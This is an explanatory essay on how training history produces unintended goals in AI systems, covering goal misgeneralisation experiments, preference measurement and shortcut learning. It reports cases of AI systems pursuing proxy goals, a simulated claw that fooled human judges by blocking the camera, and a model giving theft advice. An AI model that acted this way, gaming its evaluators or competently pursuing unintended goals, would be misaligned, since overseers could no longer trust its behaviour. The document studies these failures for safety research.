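# How training history shapes the preferences of AI systems, and why they change across deployment contexts

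## What are a trained system's preferences, and what is a proxy?

A trained AI system has preferences in the measurable sense that it tends to choose some options over others. Training produces these tendencies without programmers writing them down, and it can produce some that nobody intended.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play a video game, rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay at the far right end of the level. When they then put the coin in other places, the program generally ignored it and still ran to the far right end, competently getting past enemies and obstacles on the way.

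The vocabulary for such cases comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial and error. The program in the game is an agent. It observes a situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward, which depends on the outcome. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions based on what it observes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. After many trials it may settle on the policy of heating below 70°F and not above. Once training stops, the reward is no longer used, and only the policy remains. A language model also has a policy, which turns a prompt into text.

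A system's training history is everything that shaped its policy, in order. The coin agent's history was a long run of levels with the coin at the right-hand end. In every level, getting the coin and going right required the same moves, so the right-hand end was a proxy for the coin. A proxy is a feature or goal that went together with the intended one during training but is not the same thing. Moving the coin is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it later meets. Many shifts would not have exposed the proxy. If only the background colour had changed, for instance, going right would still have reached the coin. Exposing a proxy requires a distinguishing situation, one in which pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behaviour.

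*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes the idea by comparing the training objective U with a rival objective V. The two are ambiguous on a set of training situations if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every situation in the set. They diverge substantially if, in some situation outside the set, every policy that is optimal for V does very badly by U. When both conditions hold, training can produce a fully capable system that pursues V, because doing so would not have lowered its score in training. The result shows that this is possible but does not estimate how likely it is.

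### How researchers measure a preference

Early tests of language models borrowed questionnaires written for people, such as political compass tests and personality inventories. As *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) recounts, researchers then turned to forced pairwise choice, because models apply absolute rating scales inconsistently and a choice between two options needs no shared scale. Researchers show the model two options, make it pick one, and repeat this with many pairs. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes presenting each pair in both orders and under several rewordings, which helps to distinguish a preference from a habit of picking the first option. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models carry out the tasks they chose, so that the experiment recorded more than stated opinions.

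To turn a tally of choices into a scale, researchers give each option a score and assume that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = σ(score A − score B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model should choose A in roughly 73 of 100 trials. Equal scores give 50%. If a model instead picks A 80% of the time, the formula implies that A's score is higher by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Lambert's derivation shows that adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so a score of 2 has no meaning by itself. Equivalently, each option has a strength of e^score, and its chance of winning is its share of the combined strength.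 Researchers often call this exponential form a Boltzmann model, and it extends directly to choices among more than two options.

The Bradley-Terry formula restricts which preferences it can represent. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap in score is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and A has to beat C about 88% of the time. No scores can fit a chooser that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) identifies two assumptions the formula makes when human annotators compare answers: each answer to a given prompt has one fixed utility, and the difference between an annotator's biases towards two answers follows a logistic distribution. The second assumption is harder to satisfy with three or more answers, because the differences must add up and the sum of two independent logistic variables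 is not logistic. The first is also questionable for language models, because *Multiple latent orderings* reports that several underlying rankings predict their choices better than a single ranking does.

Fitted scores imply very little about inner wants. In the same study, models judged which of two jokes was funnier and compared the populations of US cities. Both tasks used the same procedure, yet an answer about city sizes looks more like a belief than a taste. A score summarises choices and can help predict similar ones, but it is not evidence of feelings or consciousness, and it does not show that the system contains any representation of the thing it favours.

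One could describe a bottle cap as having the goal of keeping water in the bottle, but *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that the cap does not search for ways to do this, and that its designer did the searching. Whether a system has a goal in the stronger sense therefore depends on its internal workings, which behaviour alone does not settle. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) reserves the term "internally-represented goals" for policies that consistently select behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser definition, in which behaviour is consistent with a goal if it amounts to performing that task well, and explicitly requires no inner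 goal or desire. The looser definition is enough to predict what the coin agent will do on the next level. The stricter one matters when something blocks the usual route, since a system that plans would look for another way round and a system running on habit probably would not.

### What each stage of training can leave behind

A language model's training history is longer and more varied than a game agent's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pretraining, in which developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and it can come to link things that merely occur together in the text, such as a place name and words of praise. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on selected example answers, from which a model can pick up length,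 layout and verbal habits along with helpfulness. People then compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Anything that swayed the judges, even length alone, can affect the reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring text more likely, which can amplify whatever the reward favours. For mathematics and code, developers often use an automatic check instead, and a check that looks only at the result also rewards bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer.

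The stages after pretraining are collectively called post-training. In these stages, the pairwise formula supplies the penalty that reward-model training minimises: −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer). If the reward model scores the preferred answer higher by 1, the penalty is about 0.31. If it scores the rejected answer higher by 1, the penalty is about 1.31. The penalty does not take into account why people preferred the answer. A reward model that ranks answers correctly by counting words gets the same penalty as one that ranks them correctly, by the same margins, by checking facts.

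Real training recipes repeat and reorder the stages. Lambert describes how DeepSeek trained its R1 model with reinforcement learning, sampled answers from the result, fine-tuned on a filtered set of about 800,000 examples, and then ran reinforcement learning again. This repetition can pass on unintended habits, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents one. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, however, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion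 in samples without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI later found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting but mentioned goblins and gremlins more than its predecessor did.

### Incompetence, a faulty reward and a wrong goal

Unwanted behaviour after training can have different causes, and a game that Shah and colleagues studied shows two of them. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, a partner bot that followed the correct order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which was a failure of competence. When they instead brought in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles as well as ever but followed the partner and kept collecting penalties, even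 though it could observe its past reward. This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal other than the one the training reward correctly expressed. The agent's competence made the outcome worse, because an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1, and this one ended far below zero.

Reward misspecification is a fault in the reward itself. It lets a system earn high reward without achieving the intended outcome, even in situations it was trained on. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which human judges rewarded a simulated claw for grabbing a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, and the judges rewarded this because it looked like a grasp.

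Langosco and colleagues suggest using the score to tell the last two apart. A system exploiting a misspecified reward scores high on that reward, while a system with a misgeneralised goal scores low on the reward it was trained on. A better way of judging grasps would fix the claw, but correcting the reward wouldn't help the agent that follows its partner, because its reward was already right. Ngo and colleagues add that giving a planning system a more accurate understanding of the world could make matters worse, since it would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

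Telling a wrong goal from incompetence is harder than it appears from the sphere game. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares how probable a system's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable the path would be if it were following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-directedness to a policy that kept returning to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to one that had memorised a route and performed poorly from a new starting point. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so for most systems the judgement remains informal.

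For language models, the distinction between a faulty reward and a wrong goal is also less clear. In the coin game, anyone can check that the reward was correct. But a language model's reward often comes from a reward model, which is itself a trained system with its own history and proxies. Suppose the reward model has learned from human comparisons that longer answers tend to win, and then gives a high score to a long, empty one. The reward model's proxy has failed in a new situation, and the language model's reward is misspecified as a result. The goblins also involve both problems, since the reward favoured creature words by mistake and the habit then spread to prompts where that reward never applied.

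Shah and colleagues found it hard to classify one failure of InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. They first suggested that its training had contained mostly innocent questions, for which "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it does harm" lead to the same answers. That would make the failure goal misgeneralisation. But the people who compared the answers had been told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the model did what its reward favoured. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the judges had been split. Shah and colleagues left the case open, which seems right, because the correct label depends on what the judges preferred during training, and even the developers could only guess at that.

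### Where the idea came from

Much of the early evidence concerned image classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases in which a network solved its task using a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data without being a reason for it. Networks that recognised cows on grass missed them elsewhere. A system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones, because it had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was there. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network on pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but no better than chance once the shapes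 could appear anywhere. Ordinary testing would have missed this problem because it draws its test examples from the same source as the training examples.

Hubinger and colleagues had by then extended a related worry from classifiers, whose errors are wrong labels, to systems that act. They imagined an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door was red, so that "reach a door" and "reach something red" earned the same reward, and asked what it would do among blue doors and red objects that were not doors. They called the objective that training optimises the base objective, and the objective that a trained system pursues through internal search the mesa-objective. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between these two, and the outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the designers want. Their account covered only systems that carry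 out such a search. The 2022 papers dropped that condition and looked at behaviour. Langosco and colleagues took the name "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and gave what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that they had deliberately designed many of their cases to produce the failure, which leaves open how often it arises when nobody is trying to cause it.

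## How can a system trained on the right reward learn the wrong goal?

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy using only the rewards the policy earns. If two goals call for the same actions in every training situation, policies pursuing them earn the same reward, and more training on those situations cannot separate them. Even if the reward function would favour the intended goal in other situations, this has no effect on the policy because the agent never encountered those situations in training.

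Shah and colleagues describe a booking assistant that learns from the past choices of a traveller, Alice. It scores each flight by multiplying three features (cost, number of stops, and whether the flight is at night) by weights and adding the results. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3. She once chose a nonstop night flight costing 7 units over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. Her weights give the three flights scores of −10, −12 and −13. An assistant with the weights +1, −5 and +2 scores them 9, 1 and 3, so it books the same flight. It also matches Alice's other recorded choice, which was again the nonstop flight. But its weights favour high prices and night departures. If offered a cheap day flight and an expensive night flight, both nonstop, it will book the expensive one.

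A system can learn a proxy goal even when it earns slightly less reward than the intended goal, because training then pushes against the proxy only weakly. Suppose a game agent trains on 1,000 levels, and in 10 of them the coin lies somewhere other than the right-hand end. If the agent always runs right, it misses a reward of 1 in each of those 10 levels and loses nothing in the other 990, for an average loss of 0.01 per level. If it also dies in 2% of levels, it loses another 0.02 on average, so learning to dodge enemies better could raise its reward twice as much as learning to notice the coin.

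Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) generalize this arithmetic in a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so suppose it may stop at any policy within ε of the best average reward. If α is no larger than ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy perfectly. If a share β of the levels in deployment distinguish the two goals, and that policy loses more than C in reward on each of them, its average reward falls short of the best by more than βC. In the example α is 0.01, so training that gets within 0.01 of the maximum can end with the agent that runs right. If 90% of the levels in deployment distinguish the goals, that agent loses an average of about 0.9 in reward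 per level.

The theorem describes which policies training could accept, but it doesn't predict which one training will produce. It also suggests a remedy, which is to raise α by having an adversary choose the levels where the policy scores furthest below the best possible score.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where the training objective U and a rival objective V have exactly the same optimal policies in training. Its lemma is about training strategies, meaning choices of objective, data and learning algorithm. If U and V share optimal policies in training but diverge substantially elsewhere, a strategy that may output any agent optimal for U throughout training may output one that pursues V in new situations. This is because an agent that is optimal for V everywhere is also optimal for U in training, so the strategy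 may output it.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* applies this to a model that learns to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training data, and every label is correct, so "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" earn identical scores. The two goals lead to different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Checking the training labels again would not help, because they contain no mistakes.

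The lemma depends mainly on the premise that the strategy may output *any* optimal agent. Real learning algorithms reach some policies far more readily than others, a tendency called inductive bias. The lemma would not apply to an algorithm whose bias happened to favour the intended goal. So the result shows that reward alone cannot guarantee the intended goal, and the practical question is which of the goals tied on reward a given algorithm tends to learn.

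### What makes a proxy easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, training must be varied enough to teach robust skills. An agent that practises on a handful of levels tends to memorise sequences of moves, and when the level changes it fails without competently pursuing any goal. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. The correlation in training follows from the agent's good performance there, since whatever it was pursuing must have earned reward.

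An agent that meets both conditions could still have learned the intended goal, but the conditions are very easy to meet. Langosco and colleagues observe that almost every real problem needs varied training and that complex environments are full of proxies. Shah and colleagues make a similar point with an imagined assistant that arranges Alice's social life. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, she always met friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "book what Alice prefers" led to the same bookings. Every training set holds countless features constant in this way, and nobody can list them all in advance.

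If nearly every system meets the conditions, they cannot explain why only some systems learn the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues therefore look to inductive bias and give two reasons why it may favour proxies. First, a proxy may depend on simpler features. "Right" is the same direction in every level, whereas finding a coin requires the network to pick out a small object against changing scenery. Second, a proxy may be denser, meaning that the agent meets it more often, so it gives more frequent guidance than a rare final reward. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who care about food and love. They also cite Singh and co-workers, who found that an agent with limited experience or computing power often earns *more* of the true reward when it trains on a proxy. That benefit may disappear when circumstances change.

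These are expected tendencies, and in 2022 nobody could predict from a training set which proxy an agent would learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to make that prediction, using agents from over 100 training pipelines.

### Coins, cheese and keys

The experiments that established the phenomenon used Procgen, a suite of simple video games with automatically generated levels. The usual training run covered 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps, and the network's only input was the pixels on the screen. The failures occurred despite the variety of levels because the levels did not vary in the one feature that mattered.

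The only reward in CoinRun was 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the level. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent ran past coins in new places, then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The effect is stronger than you might expect from the arithmetic above. A small average loss can still shape a policy over millions of steps, provided the agent is already skilled enough at the rest of the game for the loss to stand out.

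The original agent may not have ignored the coin completely. An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often theirs would collect an invisible one. It missed visible coins somewhat less often than invisible ones, which suggests that the coin slightly influenced its behavior. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network that had a memory. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, so it seems to have collected coins by accident. In their version, scattering the training coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere.

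Langosco and colleagues also studied the agent's two components separately. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward lies ahead, which guides the actor's learning. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimate rose sharply near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor maximizing that estimate should have stopped there or turned back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. A single training run on a correct reward had therefore produced two different proxies, the wall for the critic and the rightward direction for the actor.

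In a maze game, an agent playing a mouse was trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random spots inside a corner region, and varied the size of the region. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner then only roughly indicated where the cheese was. This is less encouraging than the CoinRun result, where a few exceptions helped a lot. Part of the reason may be that an agent that heads for the corner loses little reward when the cheese is nearby.

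Another maze experiment removed position as a clue by training the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. The agent then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way, so it had learned the colour more strongly than the shape. But the reward in training hadn't favoured shape over colour. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

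Keys and Chests tested a proxy goal that was a means to the reward. The agent collected keys in a maze, each key opened one chest, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting them was nearly the whole task. The test reversed the ratio. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in its own inventory, which was displayed in a corner of the screen.

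A language model showed loosely similar behaviour in a recent experiment. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move through a small grid towards a goal square. In one version, the grid contained a key but no door. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. It nearly always reached the goal, so the key was more a distraction than a competing goal. The model had not been through a training run in which keys were scarce. It was most likely drawn to the key because of its earlier training, where keys are usually worth having, but this is a guess.

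### Partners, trees and needless questions

Shah and colleagues set out to show that the failure also occurs outside arcade games and experiments where someone moves a coin. Their agent that followed a misleading partner is important because nobody built it to fail; another team had trained it to learn from others. The partner sometimes vanished partway through, so the agent also had to remember the right order of spheres. It never received a reward for following. However, its training included a side task of predicting the partner's location, which may have made the partner an easy cue for the network to rely on.

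Running an agent for longer than it was trained can reveal that it learned the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world where it gained 1 point for eating an apple and lost 1 for colliding with a monster. Shields earned no points, but each one destroyed the next monster to attack. Training games lasted 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always around and shields were useful. When the agent then played for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were destroyed and left apples uneaten. An agent trained on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200. The agent trained on 25-step games had some evidence that shields weren't the goal, since it had earned points from apples and never from shields, but a policy that overvalued shields still did well enough in games that short.

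In the tree world the agent brings about the shift itself. It earns 1 point for each tree it chops, and the grid holds at most 10 trees. The chance that a new tree grows at each step is

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

where n is the number of trees standing. With nine trees the chance is about 29% per step, and with one tree about 9%. With none it is one in a million. The best policy therefore chops slowly when trees are scarce. The agent learns continuously, with no resets and no separate test. At first it moves at random and seldom fells anything, so every improvement in chopping brings more reward, and "chop as fast as possible" fits its experience as well as "chop sustainably" does. Then it becomes good enough to clear the grid. A long stretch of almost no reward follows before it learns to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remain. In runs where the minimum growth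 rate was zero, the trees never came back. The agent eventually corrects itself in the gentler version, which makes this a temporary misgeneralisation, but the correction depends on the damage being reversible.

The last case involves no reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked examples. In each, a computer evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6 after asking the user for the two unknown values. The model adapted correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked a question. Given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, and answered 8 once told. Ten examples in a prompt are a very short training history, but they leave the same kind of ambiguity, because each one fits both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question first". The prompt also described a system that handles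 "zero or more unknown variables", which ruled out the second rule, but the model followed it anyway.

### Inside a maze-solving network

All of these descriptions come from watching what the agents did. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, a network with 3.5 million parameters. During its training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze.

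Mini and colleagues first examined the network's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so "it goes to the corner" is a poor summary of an agent that has served as a standard example of learning the wrong goal. They then fitted a simple statistical model to predict its choice from three inputs: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the split to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese. The model was 82.4% accurate, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The larger any of these distances was, the less likely the network was to go for the cheese.

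The effect of straight-line distance is odd because the agent sees the whole maze at once, and the time it needs to reach the cheese depends on the number of steps. Cheese just behind a long wall should therefore attract it no more than cheese the same number of steps away across the maze. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent pursues cheese simply because it is close on the screen. Their tests on other networks support this only partly. Across 13 networks with training regions of different sizes, pursuit was always less likely when the cheese was more steps away or farther from the corner. But straight-line distance from the split had no effect in three of the networks and a slight effect in the opposite direction in one.

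The researchers examined 128 channels about halfway through the network's layers. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly lines up with the picture of the maze. By eye, they found eleven channels that were active wherever the cheese was. To test whether these channels affect behaviour, they replaced the channels' values with values recorded in a different maze. The swap changed the network's most likely move at the split in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese had been in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it had been in the same place.

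They could also redirect the mouse. When they set one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer to a high value, the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the corner, and the mouse sometimes ignored the edited spot, as it sometimes ignored cheese. Editing all eleven channels instead of one worked slightly better. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it that the researchers had not found.

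Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that context decides between them. The behavioural evidence for more than one goal is good, but it is less certain what the channels represent. Subtracting the cheese's contribution from the network's activity usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding more of it did not draw the mouse to the cheese more strongly. These results fit channels that record where the cheese is at least as well as channels that make the mouse want it. A later part of the network must turn the location into a choice, and how it does so remains unexplained. A follow-up study, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, looked at an agent with several objects to collect and found strong negative activity over the regions of interest, which faded towards zero as the agent collected the objects.

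### Is "goal" the right word?

A sceptic could accept every result so far and still object to calling what the coin agent learned a goal. The agent may not be aiming for the end of the level, and may only have a habit of pressing right and jumping when something is in the way. Its behaviour at the permeable wall supports this objection. No agent had ever earned a reward beyond that wall, so an agent aiming for the place where coins lie would have had no reason to pass it. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other proxies could explain what they saw.

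The objection is weaker for the mazes. Each maze has a different layout and only one direct route to any square, so no fixed list of moves reaches the corner every time. The mouse has to respond to the walls in a way that keeps leading to the same place, which is more than "habit" usually means.

Langosco and colleagues reply to the objection with a test of goal-directedness from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018). That paper proposed that one can describe any system either as a device, which is a table linking inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which optimises a function. The better description is the one that predicts the system's behaviour more simply. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because both descriptions are about equally simple. The policy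 network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo computes its moves without any search. It is still better described as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights.

Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a number. Take every goal under consideration, work out how probable the observed path would be for an agent with that goal that sometimes makes mistakes, and average over the goals. Call the result p_agt. Do the same for every device to get p_dev. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, then

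P(agent given the path) = p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev)

If the path has a probability of 0.02 under the goals and 0.005 under the devices, for instance, the answer is 0.02 / 0.025, or 80%. Langosco and colleagues adopt a definition in which a policy shows goal misgeneralisation when it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt is on average the larger of the two.

The calculation sorted the cases on the researchers' 20 × 20 grid as they had hoped, but the test was easy because they had written the paths themselves to resemble what trained agents do. They did not run the calculation on the coin or maze networks.

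The result also depends on which devices are considered. The devices in this test could register only what kind of square lay directly ahead. Such a device has no information about its position on the grid, so it would be very unlikely to travel efficiently to one particular square. A device that could read its own coordinates might store a move for each square and make the same journey. Whether it would then beat the agent description depends on how heavily one penalises a long table. Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective and warn that, under one natural way of penalising devices, everything may start to look like an agent. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) adds that the original method, too, had been tried only in small grid worlds. It also traces the idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, roughly the view that there is no observer-independent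 fact about whether a system has goals.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) takes that point much further, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of its arguments is that behaviour doesn't settle how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that heads for cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or just food, and its behaviour in one maze fits all three. The coin agent's training runs are similarly ambiguous, fitting "the coin", "the wall", "the end of the level" and "rightwards" equally well. But further tests can partly resolve the agent's case, as the permeable wall did by separating two of the candidates. Each new situation that distinguishes between candidates narrows the list, even if no finite number of them will reduce it to one.

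Rajcic and Søgaard argue that inspecting a network's internals doesn't reliably reveal its goal either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, which they attribute to the many different ways weights can implement the same task. The experiment shows that raw weights are a poor source of evidence about goals. It is weaker evidence against the method of the maze study, which recorded the network's activity as it worked and then changed that activity to see what the mouse would do. Arghal and colleagues favour combining behavioural and internal evidence, since an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal, and an agent that behaves well may do so for the wrong reasons.

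Shah and colleagues try to separate ability from goal by counting a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system could also have achieved the intended goal in the new situation. They judge this by whether a little extra tuning would get the system to achieve it, and they call this definition of capability provisional. It does exclude an agent that cannot detect a coin at all, which the agent/device test would include as long as the agent was heading somewhere efficiently.

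The formal reply shows that "competent pursuit of the wrong thing" can be defined precisely, and that the definition separates clear cases in a simple world. It does not show that the trained networks have goals in the stricter sense of representing an outcome and choosing actions to bring it about. For the coin agent, "goal" is a convenient label for a strong tendency to go right. For the maze network, even the loose sense needs adjusting, because a single goal predicts its choices less well than two competing influences whose strength varies with distance. The underdetermination argument holds whether or not the networks have goals in the stricter sense, because it depends only on which actions earn reward, and two habits can earn equal reward in training just as easily as two goals can.

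## Can an agent's training history predict what it will prefer?

When several goals earn the same reward in training, the reward alone doesn't determine which one an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expected simpler and denser proxies to have the advantage, but that isn't specific enough to predict whether a given agent will pursue red things or crosses. Such a prediction must account for which features a network learns easily and how one round of training affects the next. Most of the evidence about features comes from classifiers, because researchers can design their training data to suit the experiment. The evidence about successive rounds comes mainly from one study of small agents in mazes, in which training history did predict preferences, with some qualifications.

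### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties of a feature: predictivity, the share of training examples in which it indicates the right label, and availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. To study the two independently, they generated data with a "core" feature and a "shortcut" feature, mixed both into a list of 100 numbers, and scaled up the shortcut's contribution to make it more available. They then measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than a statistically ideal classifier would.

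When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured this shortcut even when it was the less reliable feature. The bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear networks showed little of it, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it.

Hermann and colleagues analyse an idealised, very wide network with one layer of ReLU units (which set negative numbers to zero). They derive that the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ. Here a is the feature's amplification, and μ is the distance of its average value from zero for each label, measured in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, compared with about 0.84 for one that is right 80% of the time. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less accurate feature once that feature's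 amplification is more than about 1.5 times the other's. The derivation relies on several approximations, so the threshold in a real network is unlikely to be exactly 1.5.

The same trade-off appears in images, where a feature's size affects its availability. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. When one shape was much larger, the classifier relied on it even if its colour predicted the label less reliably. In photographs of birds, the classifier relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and shrinking the background or removing its colour made the classifier better at recognising birds outside their usual surroundings.

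Availability explains little unless researchers can estimate it before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, did this by feeding images to untrained networks and testing how well a linear readout could recover each feature from the networks' internal activity. Colour was the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture. When they trained networks on images in which two of these features predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as before training. In a separate task without images, networks relied more on a feature that a linear readout could extract and that was right 80% of the time than on a nonlinear one that was right 90% of the time.

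### How strong is the pull towards simplicity?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions before, or instead of, complicated ones. This helps when the simple function is the intended one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tests how strong the bias is when the simple function is not the intended one. It measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight cuts needed to separate the two labels using that feature alone. In one dataset, a single cut on one feature classified 95% of the examples correctly, while each of the other features was perfectly predictive but needed six cuts. Networks trained on this data relied entirely on the single-cut feature and scored about 95% on new examples. When the researchers removed that feature, the same networks learned the complicated ones and scored 100%. The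 easy, slightly unreliable feature had kept the networks from learning the better ones, even though they had the capacity and the data to do so.

This extreme result came from artificial data, but image classifiers behaved similarly. Each image showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four well-known classifiers learned only the digits, and swapping the vehicles didn't change their answers.

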